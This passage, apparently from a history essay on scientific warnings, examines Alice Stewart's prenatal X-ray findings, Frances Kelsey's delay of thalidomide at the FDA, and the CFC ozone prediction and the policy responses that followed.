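The Medical Research Council then took Stewart's warning seriously enough to commission a test of her finding. Two of the investigators, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, were highly respected for having linked smoking to lung cancer a decade earlier. *Incidence of Leukaemia after Exposure to Diagnostic Radiation in Utero* (Court Brown, Doll and Hill, 1960) used hospital records rather than mothers' memories. The investigators searched the records of eight hospitals in London and Edinburgh and identified 39,166 children whose mothers had had abdominal or pelvic X-rays while pregnant, between 1945 and 1956. They then compared the children's names with those of all the children in Britain who had died of leukaemia by the end of 1958. They found nine matches, compared with the 10.5 deaths expected from national rates.

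Whether nine deaths count against Stewart depends on how many there should have been if she was right. The number of deaths from a rare disease varies by chance, and if the expected number is m, the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−m) × m^k / k! (the Poisson distribution). With 10.5 expected, it would have taken at least 17 deaths to show a statistically significant excess by the usual one-in-20 standard. This gives:

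| True effect of X-rays on leukaemia deaths | Expected deaths | Chance of 9 or fewer | Chance of 17 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 40% | 4% |
| 40% increase | 14.7 | 8% | 31% |
| Doubling | 21 | 0.3% | 84% |

So the study was large enough to detect a doubling, and its result is hard to reconcile with one. (National rates already include some X-rayed children, so a doubling would actually have meant 19 or 20 deaths, which changes little.) But the study was much too small to rule out a 40% increase, which it would have missed about two times in three. It would have needed about 160,000 children to have an 80% chance of detecting one.

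Nine deaths against an expected 10.5 gives a relative risk of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.6. Stewart's first estimate for leukaemia was 1.92, with an interval of 1.12 to 3.28. Both results were therefore compatible with X-rays raising the risk by about 12% to 60%. A careful reader in 1960 could have concluded that Stewart had probably overestimated the risk, but not that there was no risk. The investigators wrote only that an increase in leukaemia was "not established". They also hadn't looked at other cancers, which made up about half of Stewart's cases.

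### MacMahon's hospital records

Brian MacMahon of the Harvard School of Public Health used written records to study a large population. *Prenatal X-Ray Exposure and Childhood Cancer* (MacMahon, 1962) covered 734,243 children born in 37 maternity hospitals in the north-eastern United States between 1947 and 1954. He could not read every mother's file, so he used a 1% sample to estimate how common X-rays were. He then searched death certificates for children born in the same hospitals who had died of cancer, and read their mothers' files.

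Of the 556 children from single births who had died of cancer, 85 (15.3%) had been exposed to an abdominal or pelvic X-ray before birth, compared with 770 of the 7,242 pregnancies in the sample (10.6%). After allowing for birth order and other factors, MacMahon estimated that cancer deaths were about 40% higher among the exposed children. The increase appeared in leukaemia, brain tumours and other cancers. Recall bias could not explain the increase, because hospital staff had made the pregnancy records before anyone knew which children would fall ill.

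The Royal College of Physicians calls this a vindication of Stewart. It did vindicate her claim that a link existed, but the increase was less than half the size she had first reported. Her own estimate also fell as the survey grew. Bithell and Stewart (1975), in *Pre-natal irradiation and childhood malignancy*, put the relative risk at 1.47 from 8,513 pairs. Much of that fall probably reflected a real drop in risk, because later children had received smaller doses.

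Hospital records did not settle the objection that X-rays were merely a sign of a sick pregnancy, but data on twins could test it. Doctors X-rayed 50–60% of British twins in the womb but only about 10% of single babies, mostly because they suspected twins, not because the mother was ill. If the objection were right, the exposed twins should have had little extra cancer. Mole found in 1974 that the excess per exposed child was virtually the same in twins and single births. Harvey, Boice and colleagues repeated the test in Connecticut in *Prenatal x-ray exposure and childhood cancer in twins* (1985) and found a relative risk of 2.4, but they had only 31 cases and the confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 5.9.

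MacMahon himself still suspected in 1985 that an unidentified third factor might be involved. Doubts also remained because no child exposed in the womb to the atomic bombs in Japan had developed leukaemia, though the numbers were small. Stewart had argued that the risk rose with the number of films, but Mole showed that one film could deliver more radiation than several, and the updated survey no longer showed the trend. Doll eventually changed his mind, and in 1997, 41 years after the *Lancet* letter, he and Wakeford concluded that there was "strong evidence" that low doses to the fetus cause childhood cancer.

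### What changed practice

British radiology did change sharply soon after Stewart's letter. Mole at first credited her, but withdrew this in 1990 after looking more closely at the dates and reasons. In 1956 national scientific reviews had warned that radiation reaching the ovaries and testes could damage future generations, and the next year the government set up a committee under Lord Adrian to examine medical X-rays. Its reports did not cite Stewart's papers. Radiologists began to abandon one view of the pelvis that could give the fetus four or five times as much radiation as all the other routine views together. Between May and December 1957, X-ray measurements of the pelvis in England and Wales fell from an annual rate of 26,000 to 14,000, and other obstetric X-rays of the abdomen from 82,000 to 59,000.

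In her survey, the odds ratio for cancer deaths fell from 1.62 for children born in 1954–57 to 1.23 for those born in 1958–61. Doctors had apparently prevented some childhood cancers by acting on a different warning. Studies of the children of Japanese bomb survivors have never detected the harm those doctors were trying to prevent, so the warning may have been close to a false alarm.

The drop in the number of X-rays did not last. By the 1970s British doctors were X-raying at least as large a share of pregnancies as in the mid-1950s, about 15% at the start of the decade. A quarter of the examinations were for a new purpose, judging how mature the baby was. The reduction in dose did last, because doctors took fewer films each time (an average of about 1.4 instead of just over 2), restricted the beam better and used faster film.

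In the United States, the evidence had even less visible effect. *X-ray examinations during pregnancy* (Kaczmarek, Moore and colleagues, 1989) compared national surveys from 1963 and 1980. The rate of X-rays in pregnancy fell by a third, but almost entirely because doctors took fewer chest X-rays. The number of X-rays to measure the pelvis, which expose the fetus directly, rose by 45,000 even though births fell by more than 400,000. The University of Oxford dates the first British and American recommendations against X-raying pregnant women to the 1970s, so for some of that time doctors were taking more pelvic X-rays despite advice against them.

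Ultrasound spread from about 1972 and gave doctors another way to see the baby. Mole found that it had hardly reduced the use of X-rays in pregnancy in Britain by the end of the decade, but according to the Royal College of Physicians, these X-rays had become rare by the 1980s. The timing suggests that doctors largely gave up the X-ray once they had a replacement. Stewart's evidence probably contributed to the official advice, but it is hard to find a fall in X-rays that her evidence alone would explain.

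### Prejudice or reasonable doubt?

Stewart's admirers often say her warning was rejected because she was a woman in a profession run by men, a reader rather than a professor, and head of a unit the university didn't much value. Bithell, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Childhood cancer research in Oxford I*, also mention her "pugnacious defence of her findings", which worsened her quarrel with Doll. Doll became Oxford's Regius professor of medicine in 1969, and Stewart moved her work to Birmingham when she reached retirement age in 1974. In a 1996 documentary, Doll called her "a bit slap-dash" and said she tended not to check her results. This was unfair about the X-ray findings, since Bithell and colleagues describe the great care her team took to check the mothers' reports.

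For the years before 1962, though, I think the scientific objections are enough to explain the doubt.

Stewart's result was unexpected, her method relied on memory, and there was no accepted mechanism. The best-known epidemiologists in the country also got a null result. Even so, journals published her work, health departments across the country carried out her interviews, and the Medical Research Council paid for a serious test. MacMahon was a man at Harvard with better data, and American doctors still went on measuring pelvises with X-rays, though he didn't campaign against it and his own doubts about the cause can't have helped. Prejudice is a better explanation for what happened to Stewart after 1962, when her main finding had support but her unit never received another grant from the Council.

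It was reasonable to doubt Stewart in 1956, but harder to justify X-raying pregnant women as often as before. When her letter appeared, doctors in England and Wales were taking roughly 110,000 obstetric X-rays a year. If Stewart was right about the doubling, that meant about 120 extra deaths among the children born each year, and a doctor who thought she had only a one in ten chance of being right should still have expected about 12. Some X-rays were worth that risk because they helped doctors manage a dangerous delivery. But some clinics used them to measure the pelvis of every woman having her first baby, and a senior obstetrician had been saying since 1946 that the view with the highest dose was unnecessary. Doctors would have lost very little by dropping those X-rays, so even a small chance that Stewart was right was reason enough to do it.

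## Thalidomide: a reviewer with the power to wait

Alice Stewart could publish her findings, but she couldn't stop doctors from taking X-rays. Frances Kelsey had much more power over thalidomide, though her evidence against it was much weaker. She joined the FDA in August 1960, and about a month later her supervisors gave her an application from the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati to sell thalidomide in the United States. The drug had been sold in Germany since 1957. Kelsey recalled in an oral history for the FDA that she was the newest reviewer and that her supervisors expected no problems with a sleeping pill.

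### Sixty days at a time

The FDA had sixty days from receiving an application to object to it. If it didn't, approval was automatic and the company could start selling the drug. This applied even if the staff had lost track of the date, which Kelsey understood had happened once.

To refuse thalidomide outright, Kelsey would have had to prove it was unsafe, and she had no data to do so, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* But she could tell Merrell that its application was incomplete and list what was missing. The drug then stayed off the market until the company sent more information, which started another sixty-day review. If the new material was also inadequate, she could write again.

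The burden of proof was therefore on Merrell, but only as long as someone at the FDA kept finding good reasons to ask for more. Reviewers had to specify the faults, and it was considered unfair to hold back an objection until the sixty days were nearly over.

Kelsey and two colleagues found faults in the first version. Lee Geismar, a chemist trained in Germany, noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of the German research. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals survived large doses but absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival was weak evidence that it was safe for people. Kelsey reviewed the human studies, about thirty doctors' reports, and thought most were closer to testimonials than to science. She suspected that Merrell had been careless because a drug already selling well in Europe looked certain to be approved.

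At this stage nobody had asked about pregnancy.

### From numb feet to the fetus

Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter from a doctor, Leslie Florence, in a late copy of the *British Medical Journal*. Some of Florence's patients had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. As *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts, they had developed tingling in their feet and then their hands, cold extremities and occasional unsteadiness. These were signs of peripheral neuritis, a type of nerve damage. Kelsey didn't think a simple sleeping pill should do that, and the FDA asked Merrell for more proof of safety.

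European companies already knew about the nerve damage, and it was the main reason Germany had made the drug available only on prescription. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, told Kelsey that he had seen Florence's letter at about the same time she had, but he hadn't mentioned it in their earlier phone calls. In May she wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known of the problem but had not "forthrightly disclosed" it, and he complained that her letter was slightly libellous. The FDA later investigated whether Merrell had been negligent but couldn't establish that it had been.

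The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that newborn babies couldn't break down the antibiotic chloramphenicol as adults do, and that hormones given to prevent miscarriages had masculinised some baby girls. Kelsey had also done research on quinine and embryos. She reasoned that if thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves within three or four months, it might also injure a fetus exposed to it for up to nine. Her warning was speculative, based on analogy with other drugs and on nerve damage in adults.

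Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to do a longer study, but offered to warn on the label that the drug's effects in pregnancy were unknown.

### The company's case

Merrell wanted the drug on sale by Christmas 1960, and then by Christmas 1961. Kelsey remembered its representatives telling her that Christmas was "when our best sales are". They telephoned and visited often, and she came to accept being bullied as part of the job.

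Merrell made the serious argument that people could kill themselves with barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, but would probably survive an overdose of thalidomide. Kelsey saw some truth in this, especially for people who take pills in the hope that someone will find them in time. Delay therefore had a downside for patients as well as for the company, though nobody seems to have estimated it. Kelsey decided it didn't outweigh what was still unknown about the drug.

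In September 1961 Merrell brought in its own investigators to argue for approval. The mood was hostile until someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The investigators realised that there were no data, and the criticism of the FDA stopped. Murray answered that so many people had taken the drug that doctors would have noticed any problem.

### How Lenz and McBride found the cause

Doctors in Germany had noticed a new type of malformation in babies, but they hadn't connected it to the drug. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, credit two colleagues with describing it in 1960. During 1961 doctors in many places saw it become more common. Babies were born with very short or missing limbs, a condition called phocomelia, and some also had damaged hearts, eyes or ears.

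H. Weicker, a German researcher, suspected thalidomide and wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they were seeing the same birth defects. Only one centre reported any cases, and it was in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States. He would then have expected many more cases, so he concluded that the drug could not be the cause.

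Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, got his clue to the cause of the birth defects from a mother who had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking thalidomide, according to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide*. The same symptom had worried Kelsey. Lenz went door to door questioning families. Sydney University Press reports that 41 of the 46 mothers of affected babies he asked had taken the drug in early pregnancy.

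A company representative convinced the Sydney obstetrician William McBride of thalidomide's value, and he prescribed it freely for morning sickness. McBride, who later raised a false alarm about another drug, found severe malformations in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. That was some thirteen times the usual rate, which he put at about 1.5%. Stewart had been trying to persuade doctors of a much smaller increase, a doubling in the risk of a rare disease.

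Recall bias could have affected Lenz's interviews, as critics said of Stewart's. But other evidence didn't depend on anyone's memory. Lenz and Knapp found that the new malformation affected about one in 590 of Hamburg's newborns, while other malformations had not increased. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* notes that the cases began at different times in different countries, seven to eight months after the drug went on sale in each. In Canada, for example, sales started in April 1961 and the epidemic didn't begin before December.

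### From warning to withdrawal

Lenz presented his findings at a conference in Düsseldorf on 18 November 1961. The delays below are measured from that talk, except in Australia, where the local distributor had heard of deformed babies months earlier.

| Country | Action | Time since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Company was withdrawing the drug by 30 November 1961 | Under 2 weeks |
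| Britain | Company withdrew the drug around the end of November | About 2 weeks |
| Australia | Sales ended on 29 November | About 26 weeks |
| Canada | Government had the drug withdrawn on 2 March 1962 | 15 weeks |
| United States | Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March | 16 weeks |
| United States | Merrell reported on 20 July that it had recalled its trial pills | 35 weeks |

The German company, Chemie Grünenthal, acted quickly on Lenz's warning, though only after the press had reported it. It had responded much worse to earlier reports of nerve damage. Michael Magazanik, a lawyer for Australian survivors, read the company's papers in a German archive. In an interview with Freckelton, in *Nazis, lies and spying private detectives*, he said it had denied the reports, pressured journal editors and hired detectives to spy on doctors. Magazanik was speaking as an opponent of the company,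 but its public position is not in doubt, as *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* describes it advertising the drug as completely safe until the end.

Australia had the longest delay between a first warning and the end of sales. Distillers, a British whisky company with a pharmaceutical business, sold the drug there from August 1960, according to the Senate Community Affairs References Committee. Buchanan, in *Rachel Buchanan reviews Silent Shock by Michael Magazanik*, writes that the survivors' lawyers found that executives in Distillers' Sydney office had reports of deformed babies for six months in 1961, failed to act on them and worried about what they would mean for the business. During that time a Melbourne doctor prescribed thalidomide to Wendy Rowe, whose daughter Lyn was born without arms or legs.

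The British government either didn't know this or didn't mention it. In March 1962 a minister told the House of Lords that Distillers had withdrawn the drug as soon as it learned of the German reports (British Hansard, 1962). He called the early experiments meticulous and said such risks might come with pharmaceutical progress. *The History of Thalidomide* calls the same tests superficial and finds that nobody had given the drug to pregnant animals before patients took it.

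People still had thalidomide tablets at home after the drug was withdrawn from sale. Britain's chief medical officer asked doctors to warn women about them in May 1962, more than five months after sales had stopped, according to The National Archives' *Thalidomide and society*. In Australia, nobody recalled the stock held by doctors and pharmacies. SBS's *Call for support for thalidomide survivors* reports that a later Senate inquiry concluded that faster government action might have spared about 20% of the country's survivors. The Australian health minister said in August 1962 that the federal government had no constitutional power to ban or confiscate the drug, according to the Australian Hansard (1962), much as Surgeon General Cumming had said about leaded petrol.

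### The toll, and the pills that got past Kelsey

Nobody knows how many women took thalidomide, and estimates of the harm vary. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* gives about 5,000 affected children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, with many more deaths in the womb. Buchanan cites 10,000 to 15,000 babies killed or disabled, and The Conversation's *We need answers to the thalidomide tragedy to ensure drug safety today* gives 24,000 affected births.

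The FDA identified about seventeen cases in the United States. In roughly half, the mother had obtained the drug abroad, and in the others it came from Merrell's trials. Kelsey could delay only the drug's sale. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'* quotes an FDA historian who says the law let companies distribute a new drug for testing but didn't explain in any detail how to oversee the tests.

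Merrell had given the FDA the names of thirty or forty investigators, but it had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 doctors. It had told many of them that the drug was about to go on sale and that they needn't bother much with records. Merrell had given out millions of pills in total, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*. When the news arrived from Germany, Merrell sent its first warning letter only to the investigators it had named, and the FDA assumed that these were all the doctors who had the drug.

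In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, came back from six weeks in Germany and showed Kelsey photographs and case histories. The FDA then demanded a full list of doctors from Merrell, and inspectors began visiting them one by one. Kelsey didn't claim that the inspectors had found every case. Some patients had received the pills casually and never returned, and some women might have miscarried a badly damaged embryo before they knew they were pregnant.

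Even so, the American toll was far smaller than Canada's. The Canadian government approved Merrell's drug on 1 April 1961 on the same information that the FDA had found insufficient, according to *The Canadian Tragedy*, a history by the Canadian survivors' association TVAC. *The revival of thalidomide* (2011) puts the Canadian cases at about 115. The United States had roughly ten times Canada's population, so similar use of the drug would have meant more than 1,000 American cases. This estimate is rough, because Canada left the drug on sale for three months after it was withdrawn in Germany, while Merrell had hoped to start selling in the United States several months before it could in Canada.

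### How much did Kelsey foresee?

Kelsey refused to give in, but she never claimed to have predicted what happened, though the story is usually told as if a far-sighted expert had recognised the danger. She said the FDA's objections were "on theoretical grounds", that nobody there was thinking of missing arms or legs, and that the news from Germany surprised her. She also called the review a team effort.

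The FDA might have approved the drug eventually. It was more worried about nerve damage than about pregnancy, and Merrell was willing to print warnings about both. By Kelsey's account, the company had not quite satisfied the FDA's demands when the news from Germany arrived. If Merrell's paperwork had been slightly better, thalidomide could have gone on sale in 1961 with a label advising against use in pregnancy. The label would have protected some women, but the drug did its damage early, and many women take sleeping pills before they know they are pregnant.

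Kelsey had a specific doubt, an honest account of why the evidence didn't resolve it, and a procedure that kept the drug off the market in the meantime. Henderson and Hamilton had no such procedure. The procedure would have held up a harmless drug just as effectively, so the case isn't evidence that reviewers' doubts are usually right. It does show that a reviewer needs to know little to justify waiting when delay does little harm and the drug might do severe harm.

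Waiting also worked because evidence of harm emerged within about a year, and that was because thousands of German families had taken the drug. If every country had waited, somebody would have had to run the tests that Merrell didn't want to do. Those tests might well have revealed the harm. *The History of Thalidomide* notes that researchers showed harm to the fetus in laboratory animals soon after companies withdrew the drug.

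### The laws that followed

Congress had been fighting over a new drug law for five or six years when the *Washington Post* reported on Kelsey and the trial pills. The opposition collapsed, and Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked before selling it. No earlier law had given the FDA the power to require this, according to *Thalidomide*, an account of the American response to the crisis. The amendments and the regulations of 1963 also closed the gap Merrell had used, by requiring companies to send the FDA their safety evidence before testing a drug on people, name their investigators and report alarming side effects immediately. Doctors had to obtain patients' consent, because many women in Merrell's trials had not known the drug was experimental.

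Canada tightened its own law in December 1962, and Australia set up a Drug Evaluation Committee in June 1963 (Australian Government, 2020). Britain created a Committee on Safety of Drugs and the Yellow Card scheme, one of the first national systems for reporting suspected side effects.

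## CFCs and the ozone layer: action on a prediction

In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, a family of gases used in spray cans, would thin the ozone layer. Unlike drugs, these gases could be sold in the United States without anyone first showing that they were safe. Nobody had measured any ozone loss when the chemists gave their warning, but the US government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported a clear loss.

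Thomas Midgley, whose work had also produced leaded petrol, led the team that developed CFCs in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and a leaking pipe could poison a household. CFCs don't corrode metal. They also don't burn and are barely toxic, which Midgley showed in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs were safe to have in a kitchen, so this demonstration wasn't misleading, as washing his hands in tetraethyl lead had been.

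DuPont then found that CFCs also made an ideal propellant. By 1968 Americans were buying 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. Manufacturers later used the gases to blow foam and clean circuit boards.

The gases were safe because they reacted with almost nothing, which also meant that nothing near the ground destroyed them. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air all over the Atlantic, in amounts that roughly matched all the CFCs industry had ever made. He wrote in a 1973 paper that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

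### The argument of 1974

Mario Molina had just joined Sherwood Rowland's laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, and the two set out to learn where CFCs end up. They checked the processes that usually remove pollutants from the air. CFCs hardly dissolve in water, so neither rain nor the sea removes much of them. They don't react with the chemicals that break down most other pollutants. They also don't absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, so it doesn't break them down. The only major way Molina and Rowland could find for CFCs to leave the lower atmosphere was by rising into the stratosphere.

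Ozone absorbs most of the sun's damaging ultraviolet light, including much of the band called UV-B, between 290 and 320 nanometres (Rowland (2006) reviews the physics). At 20 to 40 kilometres up, a CFC molecule is high enough to meet shorter wavelengths that never reach the ground. These split it and release a chlorine atom, which starts a cycle of two reactions:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

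In the first reaction, the chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule. In the second, the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygens pair up, and the chlorine is free again. Together the reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Chlorine is a catalyst, meaning it speeds up the reaction without being used up, so a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. According to teaching material from Columbia University, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules. The cycle eventually stops because chlorine sometimes takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which may drift down far enough for rain to wash it out.

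The quantities were worrying too. Industry made about 0.8 million tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1972, and American production had been growing by 8.7% a year. Molina and Rowland estimated that a molecule would last 40 to 150 years in the air. Because the molecules last so long, CFCs would keep building up even if emissions stayed constant, eventually reaching 10 to 30 times the 1974 amount by their estimate. CFCs would then release chlorine atoms at about the same rate as high-flying aircraft would have to emit nitric oxide molecules to reduce ozone by 6%, according to an earlier estimate. Chlorine monoxide also reacts with loose oxygen atoms six times faster than the equivalent nitrogen compound does.

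The long lifetime also made it risky to wait for proof. CFCs take years to drift up to the ozone layer, so any measured ozone loss would keep growing for a while even if production stopped that day. If the gas lasts 100 years on average, about 60% of it is still in the air 50 years after the last emission. This is an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma, because no government could have removed the gas, however much it spent.

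Molina and Rowland acknowledged gaps in their argument. They were unsure how fast air mixes upwards, and the strength of ultraviolet light at 30 kilometres was uncertain by a factor of two or three. The gap that turned out to matter most was that they had considered only reactions between gases. They wrote that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles.

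### A promise to stop

Rowland sent an early copy of the paper to the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who invited him to lecture on it in Stockholm in April 1974, as Rowland recalled in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995). The public took little notice until September, when Rowland and Molina called for an end to CFC sprays at a meeting of the American Chemical Society.

Heartland Science describes widespread disbelief among the companies that made CFCs or depended on them. They had a reasonable case, because the prediction came from a simplified model of the atmosphere, nobody had observed any ozone loss, and waiting a few more years for research seemed unlikely to do much damage. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, took out newspaper advertisements promising that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds".

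Robert Kehoe had promised the same about leaded petrol fifty years earlier. Such a promise is cheap if the evidence will take decades to arrive, or if the company gets to decide what counts as reputable. The big difference from leaded petrol was that industry didn't control the research. CFC makers had been paying for studies since 1972, but government agencies and universities had their own money, balloons and instruments, and they could check the argument one link at a time:

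| Link in the argument | What researchers found by 1976 |
|---|---|
| Nothing near the ground destroys CFCs | Searches turned up no other major way out of the air |
| CFCs reach the stratosphere | Balloons collected them there |
| Ultraviolet light splits them | Their concentration fell with height, as predicted |
| The freed chlorine attacks ozone | Instruments detected chlorine monoxide |
| The ozone layer gets thinner | No loss that anyone could separate from natural variation |

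Rowland and Molina also looked for mistakes. Early in 1976 they reported that chlorine could become locked up in chlorine nitrate, a compound they had left out. For a time this sharply reduced the predicted ozone loss, and the National Academy of Sciences, which was reviewing the question for the US government, delayed its report to take account of the finding.

### The ban on spray cans

The Academy reported in September 1976 that the theory was sound. It estimated that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, though the figure could be from 2% to 20%. It expected some regulation to be necessary, but advised the government to wait up to two years while researchers narrowed the range. Newspapers reported this both as support for a ban and as opposition to one.

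The regulators decided not to wait the two years. They proposed a ban in May 1977 and made it final the following March, with exceptions for essential uses such as some medical sprays. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 so that the EPA could act against substances it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger health. Critics no longer bore the burden of proof, at least for ozone. A year earlier, the EPA had needed a court ruling to get similar freedom to regulate leaded petrol.

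By then American demand for spray cans had already fallen by more than half since the warning. Oregon passed its own ban in 1975, and that year S. C. Johnson, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Buyers could switch to a roll-on deodorant without waiting for federal regulation. A motorist who worried about lead in 1925 could do much less, because most of the lead in the street came from other people's cars.

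Other governments had access to the same papers. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted CFC sprays. The European Community, which had large CFC producers in Britain and France, agreed in 1980 to cut CFC use in aerosols by only 30% and to cap its factories' production capacity. The factories were running below capacity, so they could still increase output under the cap.

### What the ban left out

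The United States only partly heeded the warning. It restricted the use that was easiest to give up, which made up about half of American consumption, but did not restrict CFCs in refrigeration, air conditioning, foam or solvents. Those uses kept growing in America and elsewhere, and world production stayed at around a million tonnes a year from 1974 to 1990.

The bans and the boycott seem to have delayed the growth of production considerably, even though the result looks poor. Production had been rising quickly before the warning, and if it had kept growing at the earlier American rate of 8.7% a year, it would have nearly quadrupled by 1990. This comparison overstates the effect, because growth would probably have slowed for other reasons.

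Little else happened during that time, partly because the predictions kept changing. Successive reports from the Academy estimated the eventual loss of ozone as follows:

| Report | Predicted loss if emissions continued |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

It was reasonable to take the lower numbers seriously, because the models were becoming more realistic and used better measurements of dozens of reactions. In 1980 the EPA had announced that it was considering a limit on all uses of CFCs, but the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, let the idea drop. DuPont wound down its search for substitutes at about the same time. If no further evidence had appeared after 1984, people might now consider the spray-can ban a response to a false alarm.

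Rowland kept arguing for further limits. In 1986 he asked what use it was to have a science good enough to make predictions if people only stood around waiting for them to come true.

### The hole over Antarctica

In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but didn't limit CFCs. Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was dropping sharply every spring. The October average had fallen from around 300 Dobson units to around 200. (At ground-level pressure, 300 units would make a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick.) A NASA satellite had measured the same low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors and NASA's scientists hadn't yet published an explanation.

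No model had predicted anything like this. Molina and Rowland had expected a slow thinning over the whole globe, mostly at much greater heights. The explanation was in the gap they had pointed out in 1974. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from the compounds that normally keep it harmless. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys most of the ozone at those heights within weeks. The 1984 estimate was far too low for Antarctica, even though it came from a better model than the 1976 estimate did. The models had all left out these reactions, so their agreement on this point was not evidence that they were right.

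Negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, gave poorer countries ten more years, and provided for regular reviews of the science. That month, researchers were flying aircraft through the ozone hole to find out what caused it, and they announced their evidence that chlorine was responsible only after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that the negotiators had relied on the predicted worldwide ozone loss and set the unexplained hole aside. That may be true of the formal discussions, but the hole probably made governments treat them more urgently.

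Industry's position had shifted too. In 1986 American CFC makers and users backed an international limit on growth, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Yet in early March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over much of the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, keeping the promise it had made in advertisements thirteen years earlier. Governments then tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, bringing the end of CFC production in industrial countries forward to 1996.

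### Why the first step came so early

The United States acted on the prediction largely because CFCs in spray cans were cheap to replace. Butane and propane were cheaper propellants, though flammable, and pumps and roll-ons needed no propellant at all. With replacements this cheap, even a small chance that the theory was right could justify a ban, as a very rough calculation shows. American doctors were treating at least 300,000 skin cancers a year, most of them curable, and scientists estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would let in about 2% more UV-B. If skin cancer rose in proportion to UV-B, the 7% ozone loss predicted by the Academy would eventually cause some 42,000 extra cases a year. American spray cans accounted for perhaps a quarter of the world's CFCs, so a ban might prevent about 10,000 of these cases. An official who saw only a one in ten chance that the theory was right should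 still have expected the ban to prevent about 1,000 cancers a year in the United States alone.

The same official would have found it much harder to restrict CFCs in refrigerators, because the known alternatives were the gases that CFCs had replaced. This fits well with what happened between 1974 and 1985, when governments took the cheap step first and waited for stronger evidence before taking the expensive ones.

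It also helped that other people could test the prediction before it came true, which nobody in 1925 could do with Henderson's warning about lead in the streets. Tests could have disproved several steps in Molina and Rowland's argument within two years, but none did. The results didn't prove that ozone would disappear, but they gave officials good reason to consider it more likely while the harm was still in the future.

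People already understood the harm. Congress and the newspapers had learned from a fight over supersonic airliners a few years earlier that less ozone meant more skin cancer, and the fight had also put atmospheric chemists to work on the subject. The source was also familiar. UCI News, published by Rowland's university, sums up the discovery as finding that the deodorant Right Guard "was ruining the planet".

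Rowland and Molina also spent years testifying to legislators and answering industry's objections. How much this mattered is hard to judge. Alice Stewart defended her findings just as stubbornly but mostly annoyed her colleagues. Persistence probably helped more with CFCs because new measurements kept supporting the chemists, and the decision lay with legislators, regulators and shoppers as well as the experts' own profession.

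None of this explains Europe's response very well. British and French officials knew the same chemistry, had access to the same cheap propellants and had citizens at risk of the same cancers, but they did far less. The most likely explanation is that they faced less public pressure and listened more to their own manufacturers.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that these substances have fallen about a third of the way back to their pre-hole level in the Antarctic stratosphere since peaking around 2000. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone will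 return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year can mislead in either direction. The 2025 hole was among the five or so weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which enlarged the area cold enough for the clouds to form. The agency's scientists estimate that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger than its average of 25 million if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

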